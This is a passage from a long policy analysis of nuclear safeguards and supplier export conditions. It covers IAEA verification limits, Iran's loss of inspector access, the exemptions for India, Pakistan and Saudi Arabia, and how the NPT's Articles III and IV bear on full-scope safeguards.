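The agency calls its physical checks containment and surveillance. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last measurement, so inspectors don't have to remeasure one whose seal is intact. Cameras monitor the fuel before it goes into the acid and the plutonium powder after it is canned. Instruments in the tanks track the liquid from one vessel to the next, and inspectors can compare the readings with the operator's declarations. Inspectors also check the pipework against the drawings during construction, because radiation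 later makes much of it inaccessible. A large plant has more than 1,000 pipes and lines passing through its shielding, and IAEA experts admitted that they could never completely rule out a hidden one.

These measures block many of the ways an operator could exploit the 264 kg margin, so a state could remove less than that unnoticed, though nobody has found a good way to calculate how much less. IAEA officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that large plants were "safeguardable". John Googin of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, answered that enough material for a weapon could be lost in the maze of pipes for months. Both may be right, since the officials could rely on cameras and design checks that make theft difficult, while Googin was describing what inspectors could prove by measurement. The agency can reasonably say that it has seen no sign of diversion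 at such a plant, but it cannot confirm from the accounts that all the plutonium is there.

The same study estimated that Rokkasho would also need about 45 inspectors, at a time when the agency had about 200 inspectors and assistants for the whole world. Fortunately, very few such plants exist outside the nuclear-weapon states.

### Iraq and North Korea

Even perfect measurements would have shown only whether a state's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete. Before 1991, Iraq ran its secret weapons programme alongside the work inspectors were checking, partly near the research buildings they visited. The secret work was never in the accounts, so they could balance without revealing it.

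Iraq also misused a declared research reactor that was under safeguards. It put its own undeclared uranium into the reactor and separated about 3 grams of plutonium from the uranium. That was far less than 8 kg, but the method did not affect the accounts for the declared fuel. Inspectors could have caught it only by watching what went in and out of the reactor, and the safeguards rules did not require full-time cameras at small research reactors.

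The IAEA already had a legal right to ask for a "special inspection" at an undeclared site, but inspectors needed some reason to suspect a particular place and the state's permission to enter. Member governments had also given the agency neither the money nor the political support to search for secret plants.

North Korea's agreement came into force in 1992. The inspectors' samples of plutonium and waste did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated, which suggested that it had made more before inspections began than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for access to two further sites. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

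The North Korean and Iraqi cases support different conclusions. North Korea's undeclared work had passed through a plant that inspectors could sample, and analysis of the samples exposed it. Accounting can therefore reveal secret activity that leaves traces at a declared site. Iraq had kept most of its programme away from declared sites, so better measurement at those sites would have achieved little. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding undeclared plants probably mattered more than small improvements at declared ones, but warned that diversion would become tempting again if ordinary inspections deteriorated.

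### What the Additional Protocol adds

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen its checks that states' declarations were complete, and in May 1997 its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the Protocol must report not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines and ore mills, its fuel-cycle research, even if it involves no nuclear material, its manufacture of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its trade in such equipment. Inspectors can then check whether these activities are consistent with each other. For example, if a country makes centrifuge parts but reports no enrichment and no customers, they can ask what the parts are for.

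The Protocol also gives inspectors what the agency calls complementary access. They can visit any place on a nuclear site and the mines and workshops that the state has reported. They can also visit other places that the agency names to take samples. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. The state may shield commercial or military secrets during the visit, and the agency may not use these visits as a routine way of checking everything, so this access is much narrower than a right to go anywhere at any time.

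Environmental sampling makes the visits more useful. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. By the mid-1990s, laboratories could already analyse particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass) can show that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even if the material is long gone. Inspectors still need to know roughly where to sample. The agency has satellite pictures and trade data, but it relies heavily on the intelligence that governments choose to share.

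The Protocol is voluntary, and the 1992 export rule does not require it, though some suppliers have tried to make it a condition of supply. The IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements at the end of 2024, of which 137 also had a Protocol. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines added a Protocol in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026. That makes about 140 states with both and about 44 with only a comprehensive agreement. Totals above 140 include the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are narrower.

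The agency can reach its "broader conclusion", which covers all of a state's nuclear material and not just the declared part, only if the state has the Protocol. It must also find no sign of diversion, of misuse of declared plants, or of undeclared activity anywhere in the country. It drew this conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025, while its evaluation of 63 others continued. Three years earlier the figures were 74 and 60, so new Protocols have produced hardly any net increase in the number of states with the broader conclusion.

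### Why it works at all

Inspectors can attempt full-scope verification of nuclear material largely because there is little of it to watch. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and only a few kinds of plant can produce either. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility, and it was enough for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to reach conclusions on 179 states.

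Inspectors can also use the known physics of the material to check a state's declarations without relying on the operator's honesty. Each isotope gives off radiation of characteristic energies, so a detector can identify it. A reactor running on natural or slightly enriched uranium makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 30-megawatt reactor that runs three-quarters of the time makes about 8 kg a year. Inspectors can compare the plutonium a state declares with the amount implied by the reactor's power records.

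These methods only work if inspectors can enter the sites, and states grant access more readily to an international agency than to a rival. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the IAEA took samples at North Korean plants that American officials would almost certainly never have been allowed to visit.

### The loss of access in Iran

Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian nuclear plants almost every day and could verify the enriched uranium that Iran had declared. There were already some doubts about whether Iran had declared everything, and the IAEA's board had asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material, which the agency delivered in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

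On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israeli strikes began that day. They have never seen the plant and cannot confirm where it is (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). The agency withdrew its staff from Iran later that month. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to a statement to the board by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but as of mid-November they had no access to other facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

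The agency's report of 13 November 2026 lists 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium that it can't locate or verify, along with about 8,600 kg of lower-enriched uranium (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026)). The highly enriched uranium, at 60% enrichment, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors traditionally aim to detect the loss of even one within a month, but they had lost track of this material about seventeen months before the report. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. This is a failure of correctness, which safeguards had always handled best.

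Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Whether or not that charge is true, attacks have twice followed IAEA findings, and other governments may now wonder whether disclosing a plant's location to inspectors makes it a target. War can also prevent verification in a state that cooperates. The agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material.

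In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The European Union says that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it, while Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring under threat of attack. On the European reading, Iran still meets clause (a) of the 1992 rule, even though inspectors can't find its enriched uranium. Suppliers have other grounds for refusing to sell to Iran.

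## Has the nuclear rule held, and what has it achieved?

Since 1992 suppliers have departed from the full-scope rule in three important cases. Russia sold reactor fuel to India, China built power reactors in Pakistan, and in 2008 the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India. This is a weaker record for 34 years than it may sound, because the rule affects very few countries. The NPT already obliges its non-nuclear-weapon members to have comprehensive safeguards agreements, so in practice the rule mainly restricts sales to the four states with nuclear programmes outside the treaty. Two of them, India and Pakistan, have obtained fuel or reactors anyway. The other two are Israel and, since it announced its withdrawal in 2003, North Korea.

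### Russian fuel for Tarapur

Russia relied on clause (b), the safety exception, to supply fuel to the two American-built reactors at Tarapur, saying they needed it to run safely. Russia and India reportedly made the deal in August 2000, and Russia shipped the fuel the following February, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*.

The United States objected that India had other nuclear plants that inspectors could not enter. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, State Department spokesman Reeker (2001) called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments and asked Russia to cancel the arrangement. Reeker said the "overwhelming majority" of the group's 39 members had expressed strong concerns about the plan in December 2000.

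Russia's argument was weak. A reactor that runs out of fuel can shut down, so a shortage threatens the electricity supply more than the people living nearby. If a shortage counts as a safety problem, the exception will eventually cover every reactor. But under the clause, the supplier decided whether the exception applied, and the other members could object but not overrule it.

Russia offered more fuel in 2006, and this time buyer and seller disagreed about whether the supply broke the rule. India denied any violation, on the grounds that Russia had approached the group under the safety exception (*Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs*, 2006). A spokesman for the Russian nuclear agency Rosatom, quoted in the Indian magazine Frontline, conceded that the supply violated the guidelines but said the old fuel had to be replaced for safety.

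The American objection had also weakened. In July 2005 the United States had promised to seek an exemption for India and, in the meantime, to encourage its partners to consider India's request for Tarapur fuel. Dawn reported that in March 2006 the State Department still said Russia should wait until India had met its obligations under the new US-Indian deal. By then the United States and Russia disagreed mainly about timing.

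### Chinese reactors at Chashma

China joined the group in 2004, when it was already supplying Pakistan with power reactors at Chashma. Clause (c) of the rule exempts existing agreements and contracts, so China could finish the first two reactors. According to people present when China joined, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), it told the other members that it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more power reactors. It also listed the goods it had already promised.

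In 2010 China confirmed that it would build two more reactors in Pakistan. It said the sale rested on a 2003 contract, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*. The Pakistani research centre CASS defends the sale by citing a 1986 cooperation agreement between the two countries, which had no end date and set no limit on the number of reactors.

American and European governments asked for more information at the group's 2011 meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands. China answered that the older agreement covered both reactors. A diplomat told Dawn that this was "as far as they feel they need to go".

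China's reading has some basis in the text, because clause (c) exempts "agreements" as well as contracts. But if an open-ended agreement covers reactors that nobody had ordered in 2004, the exemption never expires. The list China gave when it joined is better evidence of what the other members thought they were accepting. Still, those members had no common response. The United States was also in a weak position to insist on the rule because it had just obtained an exemption for India.

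The sales continued. Hibbs (2013) described plans for a 1,000-megawatt Chinese reactor in Karachi, which raised the same questions about the guidelines. China built two there, and both were supplying electricity by 2022.

These reactors are under IAEA safeguards, and the substitution argument applies to them only weakly. Pakistan could not have built such large plants itself, and China supplies their enriched fuel. The imported fuel therefore goes to reactors that would not otherwise exist, and frees little Pakistani uranium for weapons. The sales did more harm to the suppliers' bargaining position. Pakistan obtained a modern nuclear power industry without opening its military plants to inspectors, which left it little commercial reason to open them later.

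### The 2008 waiver for India

Russia and China each claimed to be acting within the rule. The United States instead asked the group to make an exception for India. India would not put its whole nuclear programme under safeguards, so President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh negotiated a division between its civilian and military plants.

India designated 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors as civilian. Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* explains that six of the 14 already had safeguards or were due to have them, so the plan placed eight more under safeguards. India would phase in the new inspections by 2014, and they would be permanent, as the United States had insisted. The eight reactors not designated as civilian stayed outside safeguards, as did India's enrichment and plutonium plants for the military programme.

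The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the civilian plants in August 2008, and the suppliers adopted the waiver on 6 September. The waiver lets them sell trigger-list goods to India for peaceful use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. In effect, it replaced full-scope verification with inspection of the plants India had chosen.

In return, India promised to separate its plants, accept a version of the Additional Protocol, tighten its export controls and refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and to work towards a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons. Several of these promises repeated existing policy. India had not tested since 1998, for example, and it did not accept a legal ban.

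According to the Arms Control Association, France, Russia, Britain and the United States promoted the exemption, while China, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden opposed it unless India made further disarmament commitments. The final text provides for consultations among suppliers if India conducts another nuclear test, rather than the automatic end to trade that the sceptics sought. Arms Control Today later noted that Russia's supply agreements with India did not specify whether a test would end deliveries, though a Russian diplomat said that Moscow would follow the group's rules.

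Supporters of the waiver argued that the old policy had stopped working. India had kept its weapons through three decades of restrictions and would not give them up for imported reactors. With the waiver, suppliers could at least get inspectors into eight more plants. Supporters also argued that India had a better record than Pakistan of not sharing its nuclear technology with other countries.

Critics answered that other countries had renounced nuclear weapons to get this trade, while India was getting it without doing so. The exemption encouraged other countries to expect the same. Critics also raised the substitution argument, that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons. Whether the waiver breached the NPT is a separate legal dispute.

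The Bush administration expected the waiver to lead to reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The added inspections are a real but modest gain. India could open the eight additional reactors because it did not need them for weapons, and the waiver gave inspectors no new access to the plants that mattered most.

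The bargain also shows that the old restrictions had given suppliers some leverage. India was short of uranium and wanted foreign reactors badly enough to accept permanent inspections at plants it had built itself, though the suppliers settled for much less than their rule required.

### Why suppliers do not require the Additional Protocol

Once the Additional Protocol became available in 1997, suppliers could strengthen their condition by requiring importers to adopt it. In February 2004 President Bush proposed that, from 2005, only states that had signed the Protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never adopted this as a general condition.

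The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and some of its members have not accepted an Additional Protocol. These include Argentina, which joined the group in 1994, and Brazil, which joined in 1996. Making the Protocol a condition of export would have required Brazil to agree to a rule that cut off its own imports. Brazil argues that non-nuclear-weapon states should not take on more inspections while the nuclear-weapon states make so little progress on disarmament. It also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its programme to build a nuclear-powered submarine.

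Suppliers also have customers to protect. For instance, Russia is building four reactors in Egypt, which has a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. The group could exempt existing contracts, as it did in 1992, but the Chashma dispute shows how long such exemptions can last.

Some suppliers have acted alone, as they did before 1992. Australia made the Protocol a condition of its uranium sales to non-nuclear-weapon states in 2005. The United States followed in 2019 with a weaker requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the administration cannot send Congress the assessment needed for a new nuclear agreement if the partner has no Protocol, but it can waive this restriction by submitting a report.

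In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a stricter condition for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Bush had proposed banning its sale to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant, but countries that hoped to enrich uranium in future objected to a permanent division between states with and without plants. After seven years of negotiation, the members chose a list of criteria that any state could in principle meet. One criterion is that the recipient must belong to the NPT, which excludes India despite its waiver.

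The recipient must also either have a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be implementing appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement approved by its board. Argentina and Brazil have such an arrangement. Since 1991 they have inspected each other through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control (ABACC), which works alongside the IAEA.

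The alternative got Argentina and Brazil to agree, but it does not provide the same verification as the Protocol. ABACC's inspectors check material the two countries declared. They don't have the Protocol's wider access to look for secret plants. The words "pending this" imply that a state should eventually adopt the Protocol, but the group set no deadline.

### The US-Saudi agreement

The United States itself now proposes to supply Saudi Arabia, which refuses the Protocol. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the country on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister signed it on 22 July (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires such an agreement, known as a "123 agreement", before American companies can export reactors or fuel.

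The deal does not breach the 1992 rule. Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 it gave up the small quantities protocol that had suspended most inspections. American law makes full-scope safeguards one of the minimum terms, so the agreement requires them. The dispute is about how well inspectors could find anything Saudi Arabia chose not to declare.

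Earlier American administrations had insisted on the Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia had refused it for more than a decade. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* describes one Saudi objection, that the Protocol could bring non-Muslim inspectors into Islam's holy sites. The two governments instead wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out.

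The arrangement uses some of the Protocol's methods, but only at "covered sites", where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate. Within 180 days Saudi Arabia must describe the buildings and activities at these sites, report related equipment manufacture and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle, and it must update this information every year. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit a covered site at the same short notice as under the Protocol. The IAEA's board must first approve the arrangement, and the United States has said it will transfer no nuclear material or equipment under the deal before the arrangement is in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*.

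Suppose Saudi Arabia secretly built a small centrifuge plant without American help. Under the Protocol, inspectors who suspected it could ask for access to the site. Under the bilateral agreement, they could ask only about covered sites. If visiting one of those did not settle their question, the two governments would have to consult the IAEA about what to do next, but Saudi Arabia would not have to open the suspected plant. The IAEA could still request a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement, but it has hardly ever used that power.

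The bilateral agreement therefore adds item-specific verification to a comprehensive agreement. It would help most against misuse of American technology and least against a separate Saudi programme. The IAEA also could not use it to reach its broader conclusion about the country.

#### Enrichment

The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of whether Saudi Arabia should enrich uranium. If the study supports enrichment and both governments agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could have a plant that enriches to less than 5%, the usual level for power reactors. A second study could raise the limit to just under 20%. Uranium at that level is still well below weapons grade, but most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade has already been done.

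The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. One option for Saudi Arabia is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and operate without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. But Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down, and its regulator might need some of the technical information. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study rejects an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. The published agreement does not contain that provision, though two classified side letters may explain the discrepancy.

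An American transfer would also test the compromise of 2011, because Saudi Arabia has not adopted the Protocol. One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy says such a transfer would contradict the group's guidelines unless the kingdom accepted additional measures. The administration could argue that the new bilateral arrangement, once the IAEA's board approves it, counts as one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" in the alternative clause. That would stretch a clause written for two countries that inspect each other. The clause also assumes that the recipient is on its way to adopting the Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has shown no sign of doing. The administration's published assessment does not address the conflict.

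#### The arguments

The administration says its nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia meets every requirement of American law and will bring work to American companies. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), described a multi-billion-dollar partnership with "the highest standards" of non-proliferation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia, saying "We're not the only show in town" (quoted in KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*).

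Some independent experts find the published text reassuring. One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy argues that Saudi Arabia has in effect agreed to work only with American suppliers, which gives Washington a veto over enrichment. Another agrees that exclusivity is valuable but points out that the inspections depend heavily on it. A plant supplied by another country would fall outside the covered sites. The agreement lets the two governments approve non-American suppliers, and details of the exclusive arrangement are reportedly in one of the secret letters. Exclusivity would not help inspectors find a plant that Saudi Arabia built in secret.

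WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. His view deserves some weight because the agency would have to carry them out. But he also has a reason to welcome any additional access in a country that refuses the Protocol.

Critics see a greater risk because Saudi leaders have said they would seek nuclear weapons if Iran obtained them. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other countries may now refuse the Protocol in deals with the United States or other suppliers. Sharon Squassoni's *Saudi Arabia's Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (Arms Control Today, 2026) compares the Saudi agreement to the India deal, in which American negotiators also gave up non-proliferation principles for strategic aims.

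Under a 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and the United States promised that no other Middle Eastern country would get better terms. If one did, the Emirates could ask for talks on amending the agreement to match.

Rubio's argument about competition is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Companies from Russia, China, France and South Korea had already bid for the first two Saudi reactors, and the suppliers' guidelines allowed all four countries to sell them without requiring the Protocol. Russia and China are supposed to follow the same 2011 guidelines on enrichment as the United States, and neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Russia also prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. If the United States ignores the guidelines first,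 it will be harder to hold Russia and China to them.

#### Congress

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) gives the date as 24 July, but the letter to the Speaker of the House is dated 24 August, and its arrival on 27 August is recorded in the Congressional Record. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to reject such an agreement. Because of the summer recess, the count began on 14 September and runs until 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

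As of 3 December, the Senate expected to vote the following week on a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear deal. At least one Republican, John Kennedy, planned to support it, but Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he'll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) predicted that most would back the administration. The House would also have to pass the resolution to stop the deal, and it was not expected to vote in time. Even if both chambers passed it, President Trump could veto it. Congress has never passed a resolution against a civil nuclear agreement, as Reuters' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* noted in September.

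Even then, the agreement takes effect only when the two governments exchange letters. Trump has said Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia wants a path to a Palestinian state before it recognises Israel. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could attach conditions to later exports. Senator Ed Markey asked for a written promise that Congress will vote again before any transfer of enrichment technology, but the administration had not given one, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

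### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Three countries that once had uninspected nuclear programmes later accepted comprehensive safeguards, but each decided to do so before the suppliers adopted their common rule in April 1992. Any credit due to supply conditions therefore belongs to the earlier national conditions and embargoes, and even these had mixed effects.

In Argentina and Brazil, restrictions at first encouraged the programmes that suppliers feared. The United States cut back its nuclear cooperation in the late 1970s, and both military governments began secret work on enrichment. Argentina justified its enrichment plant partly by the loss of American fuel. It could also still buy a reactor abroad without full-scope safeguards, because West Germany won the order without requiring them after Canada had insisted on them in its bid.

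The larger change was political. Civilians replaced the military governments in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. Both governments came to see their rivalry as expensive and unnecessary. In 1990 they renounced nuclear explosives, and in 1991 they set up ABACC and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

Supply conditions probably still affected the timing and form of the agreement. Both countries had unfinished German-designed reactors, and Germany began to require full-scope safeguards in 1990. Mutual inspections alone might have satisfied the neighbours but would not have satisfied foreign suppliers. The condition gave leaders who already wanted to end the rivalry a reason to bring in the IAEA as well.

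South Africa went further and built six nuclear weapons. The United States had stopped supplying it with reactor fuel in the 1970s, but South Africa had its own uranium and its own enrichment plant. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk later cited as reasons the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and the end of the Cold War, which had removed the threat the weapons were meant to deter. The government was also preparing to give up white minority rule and wanted to end its international isolation.

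Access to nuclear trade was part of what South Africa gained by joining, but it probably was not decisive, because the embargo had lasted more than a decade without stopping the country from building a bomb. In all three countries, outside suppliers had little influence while leaders wanted to keep the weapons option, and more influence once leaders had decided to give it up.

### What the statistics can tell

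Three countries are too few to show whether civilian nuclear trade makes weapons more likely, so researchers have compared many more. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 article *Spreading Temptation* used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, increased the risk, because the knowledge was also useful for weapons.

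If Fuhrmann is right, full-scope safeguards can't remove the danger of civilian trade, because inspectors can account for a country's plutonium but can't stop its engineers from applying what they have learned. Requiring these safeguards for export may still make a secret programme easier to find.

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and others disputed the finding in a published exchange with Fuhrmann in 2010. The main difficulty is that a government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help, so civilian help and weapons programmes could be correlated even if the help did not change the government's intentions. Counting agreements also treats a training programme and a reactor sale as similar events, though one may contribute far more to a weapons programme than the other. Kroenig's research found that help with sensitive technology, such as enrichment and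 reprocessing, made countries more likely to acquire weapons. That supports the suppliers' decision in 2011 to set stricter terms for this technology.

Nicholas Miller took a more favourable view of civilian programmes in his 2017 article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller studied countries with nuclear power programmes, rather than counting cooperation agreements, and found a weaker link to weapons than people commonly assume. Such programmes increase a state's technical ability to build a bomb. But they also attract foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect, and they give the state more to lose from sanctions.

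An earlier article by Miller, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), explains why that last effect is easy to overlook. Miller analysed countries from 1950 to 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. From the late 1970s, American law made the threat of sanctions credible. States that depended heavily on the United States were then less likely to start weapons programmes, and those that did start them tended to be isolated countries with little to lose. Sanctions therefore look ineffective if you count only the countries that were sanctioned.

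The same reasoning may apply to the full-scope condition, since the record includes the failures in India and Pakistan but not any country that quietly dropped the idea of an uninspected plant. But Miller's evidence concerns a country's whole relationship with the United States, including trade and military protection, and a country that supplies only reactors has much less to threaten with.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the full-scope condition. The common rule existed for only the last eight years of Fuhrmann and Miller's data, and by then nearly all potential customers had accepted comprehensive safeguards under the NPT, leaving too few countries outside for a useful comparison.

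Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) asks instead when suppliers can restrict the trade. She argues that buyers can play competing suppliers off against each other unless the great powers restrain the market. The great powers do this best when one of them dominates, and worst when several are serious rivals. On this theory, the suppliers could agree in 1992 partly because the Cold War had just ended and the United States faced no equal. The theory also fits the later exceptions fairly well. The United States could not stop China's sales to Pakistan, and it now defends its own concessions to Saudi Arabia by pointing to Chinese and Russian competition.

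## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty require, permit or forbid such conditions?

The wording of the NPT better supports the view that suppliers may require full-scope safeguards but don't have to. On that reading, suppliers departed from their own policy, but did not break the treaty, when they sold reactors and fuel to India and Pakistan. Developing countries and some lawyers argue instead that suppliers break the treaty by asking too much. That argument is weak against the full-scope condition but stronger against some of the conditions suppliers have since added.

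### What Articles III and IV require

Article III deals with safeguards and Article IV with peaceful nuclear energy. Five of their paragraphs matter here:

- Under Article III.1, each non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty undertakes to accept IAEA safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control anywhere.
- Under Article III.2, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process, use or produce it, for peaceful use in "any non-nuclear-weapon State" without safeguards. The paragraph calls for "the safeguards required by this Article" and applies them to "the source or special fissionable material".
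- Under Article III.3, those safeguards must comply with Article IV and "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties" or their cooperation in peaceful nuclear work.
- Under Article IV.1, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all the parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II".
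- Under Article IV.2, the parties promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information, and each of them has a right to take part in it. Those "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for developing areas.

The treaty's central promises are in Articles I and II. Nuclear-weapon states agree not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and the other parties agree not to make or acquire them.

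The treaty treats any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since. Article III.2 therefore binds any party that sells to India, Pakistan or Israel, even though those three countries never joined the treaty and have no duties under it.

Governments and lawyers have drawn four conclusions from these provisions:

- Suppliers must demand full-scope safeguards, because those are the safeguards that Article III requires.
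- Suppliers must demand safeguards only on the material they sell, or on material that passes through the equipment they sell.
- Suppliers may ask for more than the treaty obliges them to.
- Suppliers breach Article IV if they ask for more.

Some of these positions are compatible. A government can hold that the treaty requires safeguards only on the supplied item but lets suppliers demand more.

### Must suppliers demand full scope?

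Suppose a country outside the treaty has two reactors and wants to buy a specially designed coolant pump for one of them. If Article III.2 requires full-scope safeguards, no party may sell the pump until the buyer has opened both reactors to inspection. If it requires item-specific safeguards, the buyer has to open only the reactor that will use the pump.

The argument for full scope relies on the phrase "the safeguards required by this Article", which appears in both Article III.1 and Article III.2. In Article III.1, those safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, and a phrase normally keeps its meaning from one paragraph to the next.

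But Article III.2 requires safeguards on "the" source or special fissionable material, which most naturally means the material the supplier sells or the supplied equipment will process. The drafters had written "all" twice in Article III.1 and could have done so again. Article III.1 also binds only members, so it requires no safeguards of a country that never joined. In a sale to such a country, "the safeguards required by this Article" may therefore specify only the kind of safeguards, namely IAEA ones, and not how much they must cover.

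Suppliers have also long acted on the narrower interpretation. The Zangger Committee, whose 39 members are all parties to the treaty, exists to interpret Article III.2. Its 2026 working paper, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), still lists the item-specific conditions that the committee announced in 1974. In a paper for the NPT Review Conference (2005), the committee described full-scope safeguards as one of several conditions it was considering adding. If Article III.2 had always required full-scope safeguards, the committee's rules would by then have fallen short of the treaty for three decades.

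The parties review the treaty every five years, and the 1990 review also suggests that the treaty does not oblige suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. Its committee on safeguards recommended that suppliers require them, and also urged all states to adopt the Zangger rules for sales to non-members. If suppliers already had a legal duty to require full-scope safeguards, the recommendation would have been unnecessary and the Zangger rules would have violated that duty.

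### The dispute of 4 May 1995

In April and May 1995 the parties met in New York to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its initial 25-year term. A conference committee drafting a text on safeguards received a working paper from 37 countries on full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The sponsors included Indonesia, Malaysia and Nigeria as well as established suppliers such as Canada and Germany, but not the United States, Britain, Russia or China.

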